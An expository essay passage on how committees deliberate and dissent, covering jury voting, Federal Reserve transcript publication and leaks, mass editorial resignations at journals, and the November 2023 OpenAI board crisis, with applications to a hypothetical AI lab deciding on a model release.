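Many juries vote more than once, but they differ in when they first vote. The law firm Proskauer's *The Journey vs. the Destination* describes a "verdict-driven" style, in which jurors vote at the start and then work backwards to the most acceptable verdict. In the "evidence-driven" style, they review the evidence before voting. Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington described both styles in *Inside the Jury* (1983), after studying 69 mock juries.

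An early vote may close jurors' minds, but juries may also vote early because they already agree, so comparing them with juries that vote later can't show what the vote itself did. In *Juror First Votes in Criminal Trials*, Hannaford-Agor, Garvey and colleagues analysed about 3,000 jurors in four American cities and found that they were more likely to vote guilty at first when the evidence against the defendant was stronger. If the first majority usually prevails, that may be because it was right.

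Jurors do change their votes. *War and Peace in the Jury Room* (Sundby, 2011) uses jurors' own accounts to describe how majorities in death-penalty cases persuaded holdouts. According to *A Jury of One*, some juries acquit although most of their members first favoured conviction, and in mock juries a minority persuades others more easily when it argues for acquittal than when it argues for conviction. This is probably because the law requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, so jurors who favour acquittal only have to raise a doubt. A lab that required proof of safety before a release would give a similar advantage to those who doubt that the release is safe, while one that required proof of danger would favour those who support the release.

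The finding that least fits the idea that early talk hardens opinions comes from research on jurors who may discuss the case during the trial. *Predeliberation Juror Discussion Leads to Bias in Jury Deliberation* found that evidence heard after the discussion had relatively more influence on the verdict than evidence heard before it. If talking had fixed the jurors' views, the earlier evidence should have counted for more. The discussions changed the share of juries that found for the plaintiff by 26.5 percentage points overall.

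However, jurors who discussed the case halfway through may not have taken sides, so they could still treat the later evidence as new information. The two findings are compatible if opinions harden when people commit to a conclusion, not simply when they start talking.

### The danger of being the only one to disagree

People on a committee usually want to look competent as well as be right. Suppose a board hears two advisers, one after the other. Each is equally likely to be an expert, who is always right, or a guesser, who is right half the time, and neither knows which he is. If both say what they think and they agree, the board's estimate of the chance that the second adviser is an expert rises from 50% to 60%. If they disagree, it falls to 33%, because two experts would never disagree.

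A second adviser who privately disagrees with the first can protect his reputation by repeating what the first one said. The board then hears two opinions but learns only the first adviser's evidence. Unlike someone in an informational cascade, the second adviser isn't persuaded by the first and doesn't become more accurate by following him.

The second adviser is no longer tempted to repeat the first adviser's opinion if the board later learns the right answer and judges him by it. When the two advisers' own views conflict, each is equally likely to be right, so repeating the first opinion would not improve the second adviser's record. Concern for reputation therefore distorts a discussion most when nobody will ever learn who was right. This could easily happen with a cancelled release, because nobody finds out whether an unreleased model would have caused harm.

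A common rule is to have the most junior person speak first, so that they can't echo the senior ones. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen showed in 2001 that when experts care about their reputations, this order does not always bring out the most information.

Much of the evidence on real committees comes from the Federal Reserve's Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates and has up to 12 voting members at each meeting. Under Alan Greenspan, its chair from 1987 to 2006, members voted in alphabetical order. *Is There a Limit on FOMC Dissents?* found that a member's place in that order and the number of dissents already cast both affected whether the member dissented. Surnames have no bearing on the right interest rate, so this is fairly good evidence that speaking order matters in itself.

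Colleagues can also punish dissent. Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2026), in *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, examined the committee's discussions from 1966 to 1990 and found that dissenters had much less influence at later meetings. These meetings were closed, so excluding the public does not remove this penalty.

### When the Federal Reserve published its transcripts

Staff at the Federal Reserve had taped the committee's meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. Members thought the staff then erased them. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, Greenspan revealed that typed transcripts still existed. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later extended this to all future meetings. Researchers could therefore compare what members said when they thought nobody would read it with what they said once they knew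 people would.

Greenspan had opposed publication. He told Congress that members needed to be able to try out "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions" without worrying that these would soon become public.

In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Meade and Stasavage studied the Federal Reserve committee's meetings from 1989 to 1997. Greenspan proposed an interest rate, the other members responded, and the committee voted. After 1993, members were less likely to disagree with him aloud. Their votes did not change, which makes sense because the Federal Reserve had always published them. Members also became less likely to argue against a proposal and then vote for it.

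Most of the disagreement under Greenspan never showed up in the votes. Ellen Meade's *The FOMC* put official dissent at 7.5%, but disagreement over interest rates in the discussion at about 30%. Publication seems to have mainly silenced members who had doubts but would have voted yes anyway. A committee can therefore lose useful objections without any change in its voting record.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used software to measure what members talked about over the same period. They expected publication to make members prepare better, because outsiders could now judge their work, and also make them more afraid to stand out. Both effects should be stronger for newcomers, who still had a reputation to build.

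The table covers the part of the meeting where members debated policy. The last column is the difference between a newcomer's reaction and that of a colleague with 20 more years at the Federal Reserve. All figures are percentages of the average before publication.

| | Average change | Newcomers compared with veterans |
|---|---|---|
| **Words spoken** | +30% | No clear difference |
| **Separate statements** | −16% | −34% |
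| **Questions asked** | −29% | −52% |
| **Numbers mentioned** | +45% | +78% |

Members gave longer prepared speeches with more figures and asked each other fewer questions. Newcomers also kept to a narrower range of topics in the policy debate and were more likely to go along with Greenspan. The averages for all members are less reliable than the comparison of newcomers with veterans, because the Federal Reserve began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993 and may have removed some short interruptions.

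Members spent several weeks preparing for the earlier part of the meeting, in which they described the state of the economy. Here, by contrast, newcomers now brought more data and covered a wider range of topics than before. The topics they raised also became a better predictor of what their colleagues, including Greenspan, would discuss later. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the gain from better preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity.

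That conclusion depends on treating influence over the topics of conversation as a sign of useful information. Hansen and colleagues acknowledged that such influence does not show that interest-rate decisions improved. Their own measure of dissent showed no clear change on average, and Meade and Stasavage's measure showed no clear difference between newcomers and veterans.

Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, went further and estimated how often members were right, using 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. Like Meade and Stasavage, they found less disagreement after publication. Governors had disagreed with the chair 29% of the time, and this fell by about 10 percentage points, while the drop among regional presidents was about 4 points. But they estimated that publication made members more likely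 to recommend the right policy overall, although their recommendations improved in recessions and got worse in booms.

The proposed explanation is that some members habitually lean towards high or low interest rates. A member who wants to look like an impartial expert has to suppress that habit when outsiders will read the transcript, which reduces disagreement and improves the advice. Less dissent is therefore not always a bad sign, because some of the missing objections may have been predictable. However, nobody can observe the correct interest rate directly, so the accuracy figures are reliable only if the model describes the committee well.

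Publication also gave members a chance to impress an outside audience. Iaryczower and colleagues found that the regional presidents' positions clearly followed unemployment in their own districts only after 1993. In their model, large differences between regions led to more policy errors when the discussions were public, but not when they were private.

The Bank of England has tried to get better preparation without conformity. Hansen and colleagues described how its rate-setters debate freely on the first day of a meeting and read prepared statements on the second. In 2015, the Bank decided to publish transcripts of only the second day, eight years after each meeting. A lab's board could similarly publish each director's final reasons and keep the exploratory discussion private.

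### Hinting at the answer before the meeting

The transcripts come out years after a decision, while a director who writes a newspaper article wants to affect the next decision. Federal Reserve officials also try to influence upcoming decisions, through speeches, interviews and anonymous leaks. Vissing-Jorgensen (2020), in *Central Banking with Many Voices*, described the result as an arms race. Once its officials have hinted at a policy, the Federal Reserve looks erratic if it does something else, so an official who changes market expectations can change the decision.

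Suppose one member wants an interest rate of 4% and another wants 5%. If neither says anything, they settle on 4.5%. If either has leaked a preference, they settle halfway between 4.5% and the rate the markets think the committee favours. If only the second member leaks, and convinces the markets that the committee favours 5%, the rate is 4.75%. The first member has the same reason to leak in the other direction. If both leak, the leaks cancel out, so the markets expect 4.5% and neither member gains anything.

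But the leaks have left the two members less free to respond to news. Suppose a report arrives just before the meeting and makes both members want a rate 0.3 points higher than before. The rate would rise by 0.3 points without the leaks, but now it rises by only 0.15 because the markets still expect 4.5%. This is another prisoner's dilemma, like the one between the two department heads who each claimed 60 units of computing time.

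In Vissing-Jorgensen's model, both members are certain to speak publicly only if they disagree strongly compared with what they still expect to learn, and can shift the markets' beliefs far enough. Half the gap between their preferred rates has to be more than about 1.4 times the typical size of the news, so with a gap of one point, typical news has to be less than about 0.35 points. If they expect bigger news, each wants to stay free to respond to it, and they can both keep quiet in equilibrium.

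By the same reasoning, an important test on Friday might discourage people from declaring on Tuesday, if both sides would want to act on the result. A race is more likely when people have made up their minds and don't expect to learn much. Vissing-Jorgensen also suggested, without developing the idea, that the first leak might stick in people's minds even after a rival corrects it. Members would then have a reason to leak as early as possible.

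Her historical evidence fits the idea that public statements reduce flexibility. From 1982 to 1993, the committee made two-thirds of its changes to the target interest rate between scheduled meetings. After it began announcing changes publicly in 1994, that share fell to 11%. Other things also changed in those years, so the announcements may not explain all of the drop. In 2012, Richard Fisher, the president of the Dallas Fed, asked his colleagues to keep every option open and not to argue for a policy on the grounds that the markets expected it.

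Leaks can also shrink the group that deliberates. Vissing-Jorgensen cites a 1986 survey of about 500 current and former US government officials, in which 74% said they had worried about leaks. Of those, 77% had responded by involving fewer people in decisions and 75% by putting less in writing. If a researcher takes a dispute to the press, the board may stop inviting researchers to its meetings.

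### The argument over closed doors

The delegates who wrote the US Constitution in 1787 met in secret. James Madison, a delegate, believed that they would otherwise have been reluctant to give their true opinions, as Meade and Stasavage recount. He later added that if the delegates had committed themselves publicly at the start, they would have felt that consistency required them to stand their ground.

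The political theorist Jon Elster compared this convention with the French assembly that began work on a constitution in 1789 and debated in front of noisy public galleries. He thought secrecy made the American discussions more serious and made it easier for delegates to change their minds, but also easier for them to bargain openly over their own interests. Speakers in Paris played to the crowd, but what Elster called "the civilizing force of hypocrisy" limited what they could ask for, because they had to present their demands as good for everyone.

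A lab's directors could face the same discipline. In private, a director might argue for a release because a competitor is about to launch or because good news would help the share price. In public, he would have to argue that the model is safe, and other people could check whether that is true. The discipline is weaker if he mainly wants to please his own supporters. According to Iaryczower and colleagues, a 2007 paper by David Stasavage showed that speakers who care enough about their reputations may tell an audience only what it wants to hear, so that a public debate conveys no information.

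Secrecy can also hide capture, in which decision-makers serve an outside interest instead of the people they are supposed to serve. Confidential discussions are valuable to anyone who learns about them. In 2011 Daniel Tarullo, a Federal Reserve governor, complained to colleagues about someone who talked to most or all of the committee's members and then to a group of paying clients. Jeffrey Lacker, the president of the Richmond Fed, resigned in 2017 after admitting that he had discussed confidential deliberations with a financial analyst.

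A rule of silence does the most harm to a minority that is going to lose the vote, because somebody with two votes out of seven may have no way to influence the result without breaking it. In the 1986 survey, 42% of the officials said they had at some point felt it was appropriate to leak. Their most common reasons were to correct false or misleading information and to draw attention to an issue or a policy option, and 64% mentioned winning support from the public or another outside group.

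Outsiders also learn little from a committee that never disagrees in public. In a paper on the Federal Reserve's governance, Lacker (2024), by then a critic of the institution, found it striking that so few members had expressed differing views in speeches and interviews when economists outside the Fed disagreed widely. The silence raised doubts about whether anyone was challenging the decisions internally.

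Public disagreement has since returned. KPMG's *Warsh's short-lived honeymoon* (2026) reports that three regional presidents voted for higher rates in July 2026. One of them, Lorie Logan of Dallas, had called for "modestly" higher rates before the meeting but would not say how she would vote, according to Newsquawk's *Today's Fedspeak includes hawkish dissenters Hammack, Kashkari, Logan* (2026). This made her view public but left her some room to change it. Another, Neel Kashkari of Minneapolis, published his reasons in *Statement on My FOMC Dissent* after the vote, when they could no longer interfere with the discussion.

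Whether a member of a lab's board should speak out early depends largely on whether the board would otherwise listen to the evidence. In the example of the 90% test, let q be the probability that the board will act on the result. Its chance of making the right decision is then

60% + q × 30 points

Suppose a director thinks q is 90% if everyone keeps quiet, so the board will be right 87% of the time. If she starts a public fight and the two sides dig in, q might fall to 50%, and the board would be right only 75% of the time. Now suppose the majority has privately decided to ship and q is only 10%. The board would then be right 63% of the time if she kept quiet. If outside pressure raised q to 50%, speaking out would improve the board's accuracy by 12 points, the same amount it lowered it in the first case.

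People in a dispute tend to think their opponents have stopped listening, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether they are right. The board's past behaviour offers some evidence. If it has delayed releases after bad test results before, there is a good case for leaving it alone until Friday. If it has never changed a decision because of a test, the director has less to lose by going public. She can also limit the damage by demanding that the board wait for the test and say beforehand which results would stop the release. She could then accept a clean result without retracting anything.

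## Threats to resign together

A director who thinks the board has stopped listening can also leave, or threaten to. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation gets worse: voice, which means complaining or proposing changes from inside, and exit, which means leaving. He argued that voice works when exit is credible, because the people in charge then have something to lose by not listening.

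A threat to resign together can give power to people with no vote. From 1986 onwards, the economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed a theory of the firm that separates assets from people. The owner of an asset, such as a building or a brand, can decide anything about its use that contracts leave open. But nobody can own another person's skills or reputation. If an asset is worth much less without the people who work with it, its owner may give way to them despite having the formal right to refuse. Their bargaining power depends on their outside option, which is what they would get by leaving.

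The theory is difficult to test because most such disputes happen in private. *Owning What Can Quit* (Cumming, 2026) looked at academic journals, where these disputes often become public. A commercial publisher usually owns the journal's title, but the journal's reputation depends on scholars who typically don't work for the publisher. These scholars can resign together and start a rival journal.

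### What the leavers can take with them

In Cumming's model, a publisher wants to replace a journal's editor so that it can pursue a new policy, such as publishing many more papers. The policy is worth G to the publisher and does harm C to the editorial board. If the publisher goes ahead, the board can stay or leave. By leaving, it takes a share θ of the journal's reputation, R, but starting again costs F, which covers finding a host, raising money and getting everyone to move. The full model lets the two sides value reputation differently. If both value it one for one, the board prefers to leave when

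F < θR + C

The publisher loses θR if the board leaves, so it backs down only if it expects the board to leave and G is smaller than θR.

Suppose R is 100, θ is 0.4, C is 10, F is 60 and G is 30.

| | Publisher gets | Board gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Publisher withdraws** | 0 | 0 |
| **Publisher proceeds, board stays** | 30 | −10 |
| **Publisher proceeds, board leaves** | 30 − 40 = −10 | 40 − 60 = −20 |

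The publisher would rather drop the policy than lose the board. But the board would be worse off leaving than staying, and the publisher can work this out, so it goes ahead with the policy and the board stays. Telling the publisher that everyone will quit makes no difference, because saying so doesn't commit anyone to quitting.

Now suppose the board members first pledge in public to resign if the publisher proceeds, and that they would lose d = 15 in credibility by breaking the pledge (an audience cost). Staying would leave them with −10 − 15 = −25, which is worse than the −20 they get by leaving. The publisher can expect them to resign, so it withdraws, and no one resigns or loses credibility.

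With a pledge, the board leaves if F < θR + C + d. In this example, the pledge makes a difference when starting again costs between 50 and 65. Below 50 the board would leave anyway, and above 65 it would break its pledge, which the publisher knows. A pledge is also useless against a publisher that wants its policy badly enough. If G were 50, the publisher would proceed even though the board was certain to leave, and a board that had pledged would end up with −20 instead of −10.

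Publishers don't usually know how hard it would be for a board to start again. With G back at 30, a publisher that thinks the board will leave with probability q expects 30 − 40q from proceeding, so it proceeds unless q is above 75%. It will sometimes guess wrong and lose a board it would have preferred to keep.

Cumming argued that a pledge is informative here too, since a board that would not carry it out risks losing d. But his proof covers only the case where the publisher knows F, and when d is small a board may gain by bluffing. For example, a board for which F is 80 might get −10 if it says nothing and the publisher proceeds, −25 if it pledges and the publisher calls its bluff, and 0 if the publisher gives way. Bluffing is then worthwhile if publishers give way to more than 60% of pledges. Sawada and colleagues found the same weakness in threats backed by small audience costs.

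### The walkout at a game theory journal

The academic publisher Elsevier owns *Games and Economic Behavior*, a leading game theory journal. In late July 2026 it told the editor-in-chief, Hervé Moulin, that it would not renew his contract. Moulin, Bikhchandani and colleagues (2026) told the journal's advisory editors that Elsevier had said it wanted the journal to fit better with its strategic priorities. The other six editors sent a joint letter asking for an explanation. Elsevier replied that it had the legal power to make the decision, and began looking for new editors without consulting the board. By 14 August all seven editors had resigned, giving the required three months' notice. One of them, Sushil Bikhchandani, co-wrote the paper on informational cascades discussed earlier.

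Within days, 58 of the 62 advisory editors had resigned too, according to Retraction Watch's *Editors of economics journal resign after Elsevier doesn’t renew EIC’s contract*. Elsevier gave the board a different account, saying that it had raised the question of successors to involve Moulin and that he had withdrawn from the discussions.

The editors were in a fairly strong position because nearly all of their colleagues were willing to leave and the journal was one of the Game Theory Society's two official journals. But Elsevier had already made its decision when they objected, and neither their letter nor Retraction Watch mentions an earlier pledge to resign. Retraction Watch's *Game theory society yanks support for journal* (2026) reported that the society waited until 9 October to announce that it was ending its association with the journal. The society also said it was exploring a journal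 of its own. So in July, Elsevier could not be sure how many people would leave or whether anyone would take them in. It may have underestimated the board, or expected the walkout and wanted the change anyway.

The notice period gave Elsevier three months to reconsider. Cumming's model allows for this. If reversing would recover a share ρ of the reputation that is about to leave, and would itself cost the publisher K, the publisher reverses only if

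ρθR > G + K

K includes any promises the publisher has made to new editors, and the encouragement that a reversal would give to boards at its other journals. In the example, a reversal that recovered 80% of the loss would save the publisher 32. Since the policy is worth 30, the publisher will hold firm if K is above 2. If the dispute were over a single paper worth 2 to the publisher, K would have to be above 30.

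### Fifty-seven resignations

The news site Retraction Watch keeps a list of mass resignations at academic journals since 2015, and *Games and Economic Behavior* is the 57th entry. Cumming coded all of the resignations and found that the journal's owner changed course afterwards in only three cases, and in none of the 19 where it had pushed out or replaced editors.

The three reversals all concerned individual papers. This fits the model, because the owner had little to gain by holding firm, but the reversals are weak evidence that resigning works. At *Third World Quarterly*, the stated reason for withdrawing a disputed essay was that someone had threatened the editor, and another journal retracted its disputed papers more than two years after the resignations. The difference between none in 19 and three in 38 could easily be chance. Cumming's appendix marks four further cases as unclear,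 including one of the 19.

In 2018 the publisher Wiley tried to appoint new chief editors of the *European Law Journal* without consulting its board. The board protested, and before anyone had resigned, Wiley agreed to an open competition run by a committee of board representatives. It is not known whether any members had pledged to resign. The board resigned in 2020 over a new contract.

Like the crises that historians studied, mass resignations are a biased sample. The list leaves out owners who gave way before anyone resigned, so it cannot show how often threats succeed. Owners may also leave strong boards alone, so those boards never need to make a threat. Cumming looked for signs of this among Elsevier's economics, finance and accounting journals. Elsevier had reportedly limited chief editors to ten years, but of 26 long-serving editors he could trace, 18 stayed on past 2015. None of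 the five at top-rated journals left between 2010 and 2015, compared with 7 of the 16 at lower-rated ones. This would be expected if the publisher avoided disputes it might lose, but the difference could be chance, and most of those who left gave no public reason.

Cumming also has a stake in the subject. Elsevier appointed him and two other editors to take over *Finance Research Letters* in 2014, and he later had a separate dispute with the company. He disclosed both. He used Anthropic's Claude to produce the first codes for the 57 cases and to draft parts of the model and its proofs, then reviewed the results. Some of the codes are judgement calls, such as who owned a title when no public source identified the owner. The small number of reversals is less open to doubt, because reversals are public events and he gives sources for each code.

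### Leaving alone or leaving together

The examples so far treat the board as a single person, but each member has to decide individually whether to resign. Suppose a journal has ten editors, and a new journal needs at least six of them to succeed. A place at a successful new journal adds 20 to an editor's payoff, and staying under the publisher's policy subtracts 10. Moving subtracts 5 for one editor, 20 for each of seven editors and 40 for each of the other two.

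The editor who would lose only 5 by moving will leave even if the new journal fails, because staying means losing 10. The two who would lose 40 by moving will stay whatever happens. Each of the other seven gets 20 − 20 = 0 by leaving if the new journal succeeds and −20 if it fails, compared with −10 for staying. They will leave only if they expect at least five others to leave, much like someone who will sign an open letter only after a threshold number of others have signed.

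There are therefore two equilibria. In one, eight editors leave and found a journal. In the other, one editor leaves and the rest stay, although seven of them would have been better off if they had all left together.

A host, such as a scholarly society or a university press, can remove the bad equilibrium by promising in advance to support the new journal however many editors come. Each of the seven then gets 0 by leaving and −10 by staying, regardless of what the others do, so eight leave. The promise has to be unconditional, because if the host would act only once six editors had signed up, each of the seven would still have to guess what the others would do. A public letter signed by most of the board can help by showing everyone's intentions, but each signer still risks the others not following through.

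A host also makes the threat more believable to the owner. In the earlier example, the board needed a pledge because starting again would cost it 60. If a host covered 15 of that, the board's cost would fall to 45, and it would leave even without a pledge. The publisher would then withdraw, and the host might never have to act on its offer. Microsoft's offer of jobs to OpenAI's staff in November 2023 may have had this effect.

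Some boards have resigned with a new publisher already lined up. Open Access Directory's *Journal declarations of independence* reports that the entire board of *Labor History*, more than 40 people, resigned in July 2003 over the journal's price and its lack of editorial independence. They then launched a new journal, *Labor*, with the nonprofit Duke University Press.

Cumming counted how often departing editors launched or announced a new journal. He treated a society's backing as a sign that editors could take more of the old journal's reputation with them. He also assumed that starting a new journal is expensive in medicine because the field has few nonprofit hosts.

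| | Mass resignations | Followed by a new journal |
|---|---|---|
| **Publisher owns the title, society backs the journal** | 7 | 6 |
| **Publisher owns the title, no society involved** | 38 | 17 |
| **Society owns the title** | 8 | 1 |
| **Medicine and life sciences** | 19 | 3 |
| **All other fields** | 38 | 22 |

The result for medicine is more reliable than the difference between the first two rows. That difference largely disappears without two of the six new journals in the top row, which were still only plans in October 2026. But medical journals may differ in other ways, such as how hard it is to get a new journal indexed.

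Under the coordination model, a board either resigns almost entirely and founds a new journal, or loses a few members and founds nothing. *Finance Research Letters* fits the second pattern. Elsevier told the journal's board about the new editors in November 2014, after appointing them. Several members resigned one by one, but no organisation was ready to host a rival journal and nobody started one. The new editors had planned to attract many more submissions. The number of papers published later rose almost fourfold relative to comparable journals, although it had begun to grow before they took over.

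Other boards fit neither pattern. Retraction Watch's *45 editors resign from math journal* reported that 45 of the 48 board members of the *Journal of Approximation Theory* resigned after Elsevier replaced an editor-in-chief who had served for 35 years. Cumming recorded no new journal. Professors may lose so little by giving up an editorial post that most of a board will resign in protest without a new journal to join.

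### What an owner keeps

A journal can keep its reputation even after all its editors resign, because universities hire and promote people using ranking lists that rate a journal's title, not its editors. A new journal starts without a rating, so authors have a reason to keep submitting to the old one. Contracts can also delay editors from joining a new journal. When the European Economic Association left an Elsevier journal in 2003 and launched its own, two former editors could not join until their noncompete clauses expired. By 2010 a leading British guide ranked the new journal above the old one, and the association's backing seems to have helped it overcome these obstacles.

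Cumming found similar disputes elsewhere. In 2010, volunteers who wrote the free office software OpenOffice set up a foundation and continued their work as LibreOffice, while the company Oracle kept the old name. Staff at the sports website Deadspin resigned after its owners told them in 2019 to stick to sports, and 18 of them founded a company that they own.

If an AI lab's engineers resigned together, its owner would keep the models and computers as well as the name. The engineers could therefore take much of the lab's value with them only if another company could give them comparable equipment. They might also lose salaries and shares, whereas most journal editors who resign keep their university jobs. But a lab that lost most of its engineers might be unable to improve its models, which would be very damaging in a fast-moving industry.

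Whether a threat to resign succeeds depends on what the leavers can take with them, so it can succeed even if they are wrong about the decision. In the worked example, the pledge stopped a policy that would have gained the publisher 30 and harmed the board by only 10. In the invented dispute over a model's release, whatever the outside testers found, the product engineers' threat to leave would influence the board more than the safety researchers' if only the engineers could easily find jobs at a rival, or if the lab's income depended much more on them.

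A pledge to resign can also outlast the reason for making it, as the chief executive's announcement did in that dispute. If the journal's board learned after pledging that the new policy would harm it by 6 rather than 10, it would still lose more by staying (6 + 15 = 21) than by leaving (20), so it would resign if the publisher went ahead.

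## OpenAI, November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board announced that it had dismissed Sam Altman. Nearly the entire staff threatened to resign on Monday, and on Tuesday night the directors gave way and agreed to take him back. By contrast, Cumming found that journal owners almost never gave way when their editors resigned together.

Much of the evidence about those five days comes from the spring 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused them of turning a charity into a business to enrich themselves. Altman's honesty mattered to the case, so lawyers questioned several of the people who had dismissed him and showed the jury private messages from that weekend.

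The trial did not settle whether the directors had good reason to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive. On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and it did not rule on the merits of his complaint, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal, The Free Press Journal reported. A ruling on the merits would not have settled the question either, because Musk's complaint was about OpenAI's nonprofit purpose.

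### Four votes out of six

OpenAI's board had six members. Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked for the company. The other three were independent directors with no shares in it: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University.

Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year. In sworn testimony from October 2025, published as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The board reached that point after several directors left in quick succession. The three independent directors still needed his vote, and if any of the four had changed sides, the vote would have been tied three to three.

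The independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he wrote them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He didn't show it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever didn't check her accounts with the colleagues they concerned, and said it hadn't occurred to him to do so.

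Toner and McCauley gave similar reasons for the dismissal. Toner attributed it to "a pattern of behavior" relating to Altman's candour and his resistance to oversight, rather than to a single cause (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). She also said the board often learned of big developments at OpenAI from Twitter (Big Technology, *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*). McCauley testified that the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them (Piedmont Exedra, a local news site).

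Murati testified that Altman had told her the legal department thought a new model did not need to go before OpenAI's safety board. A lawyer asked her whether he had been telling the truth, and she said no, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. Altman told the jury that he had not tried to deceive the board, and spoke of "misunderstandings" and a breakdown of trust.

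### Friday to Sunday

*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that the four directors signed a document on Thursday 16 November dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. OpenAI (2023) announced the decision on Friday. The directors wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. When the Associated Press (2023) asked what the lack of candour was about, a spokesperson did not immediately respond.

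The board also removed Brockman as chairman but said he would stay on as an executive. He resigned within hours and posted his note to staff on X, as Fortune's *Sam Altman out as OpenAI CEO* (2023) reported.

McCauley testified that she and her colleagues heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Hundreds of employees joined a campaign on X, posting hearts to support Altman's return, and many posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people". The posts made support for Altman common knowledge, though they gave no new information about why the board had acted.

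Sutskever said that on the Saturday or Sunday the directors discussed a merger in which OpenAI's rival Anthropic would take over leadership of the company. A workable merger would have given them somebody to run OpenAI if its executives left. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea. The other directors were more supportive, Toner most of all, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks soon ended.

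At a meeting after the dismissal, the executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent. OpenAI's mission is to make sure that advanced AI benefits humanity, and a director could reasonably think that the company's survival would not always serve that mission. Her reply also made sense as bargaining, because threatening to destroy something has little effect on people who are willing to lose it. But the staff later quoted the remark in their letter as a reason for the directors to resign.

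On Sunday the board said in a statement that it "firmly stands by its decision" as the only way to defend the mission. Murati, who was still interim chief executive, texted Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that she was not putting her name on it. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, the directors replaced her that night with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, although Altman had been back at OpenAI's headquarters. Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* reported that Sutskever told staff Altman would definitely not return as chief executive. The same day, Microsoft promised to hire Altman, Brockman and any other OpenAI employee who wanted to join them in a new research subsidiary.

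The two sides were more flexible in private. Altman and Murati exchanged 78 text messages between early Sunday evening and Monday morning. In one, Altman wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to an arrangement that Altman and Nadella had told D'Angelo would not work. Later Altman asked Murati whether things were going well or badly, and she answered, "Directionally very bad." The board wanted a new chief executive in place that night. Altman replied that he was "still willing to just walk away" if that would help.

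Field puts this exchange at about 2.30 on Monday morning. That is hard to reconcile with reports that the board chose Shear on Sunday night, unless the times on the messages are in another time zone.

Altman also asked whether it was time to send the board a letter from the employees. Murati told him it "wouldn't matter" because the directors did not care if everyone quit.

### The letter

The staff sent the letter anyway, with Murati's name first among the signatures. They accused the board of being incompetent to oversee OpenAI and demanded that all the directors resign and reinstate Altman and Brockman. Otherwise, the signers wrote, they "may choose to resign" and join the new Microsoft subsidiary, where Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone.

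Early on Monday she texted Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, that they were close to getting the board to resign and that Sutskever had signed. Sutskever also apologised on social media for his part in the dismissal. He had told staff only the night before that Altman was not coming back.

The number of signatories rose quickly. The first figure in the table comes from InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*, the next two from Silicon Republic (2023), and the last from The Irish Times, which put the workforce at 770.

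| Signatures | Employees who had not signed |
|---|---|
| More than 500 | Fewer than 270 |
| 599 | 171 |
| About 700 | About 70 |
| 738 | 32 |
| 747, by the end of Monday | 23 |

The letter mentions Murati's replacement, which happened on Sunday night, so nearly all these people signed that version within about a day.

The three remaining directors did not give way on Monday. A person with direct knowledge of the negotiations told reporters that the directors were prepared to test whether the staff would really leave. Investors looked into suing the board, and one investor, Vinod Khosla, called on Shear to quit. OpenAI's customers were talking to its competitors, which were also trying to hire its staff. Nadella said on television that he would support Altman whether he worked at OpenAI or at Microsoft. Late that night, a vice-president told employees that talks would resume in the morning.

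### The settlement

Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director. The staff had suggested Taylor in their letter, but they did not get everything they had asked for, since D'Angelo remained and neither Altman nor Brockman got his board seat back at first.

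Microsoft helped choose the replacement directors. Nadella testified that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 candidates, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. They vetoed at least two, and one of the 14 later joined the board. Nadella described their input as suggestions, but Microsoft had just offered to employ OpenAI's whole staff, so the board would have found its suggestions difficult to ignore.

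Taylor and Summers then oversaw an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the firm had found a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board. The firm concluded that the directors had the power to dismiss him but that his conduct had not required it.

### Why did 747 people sign?

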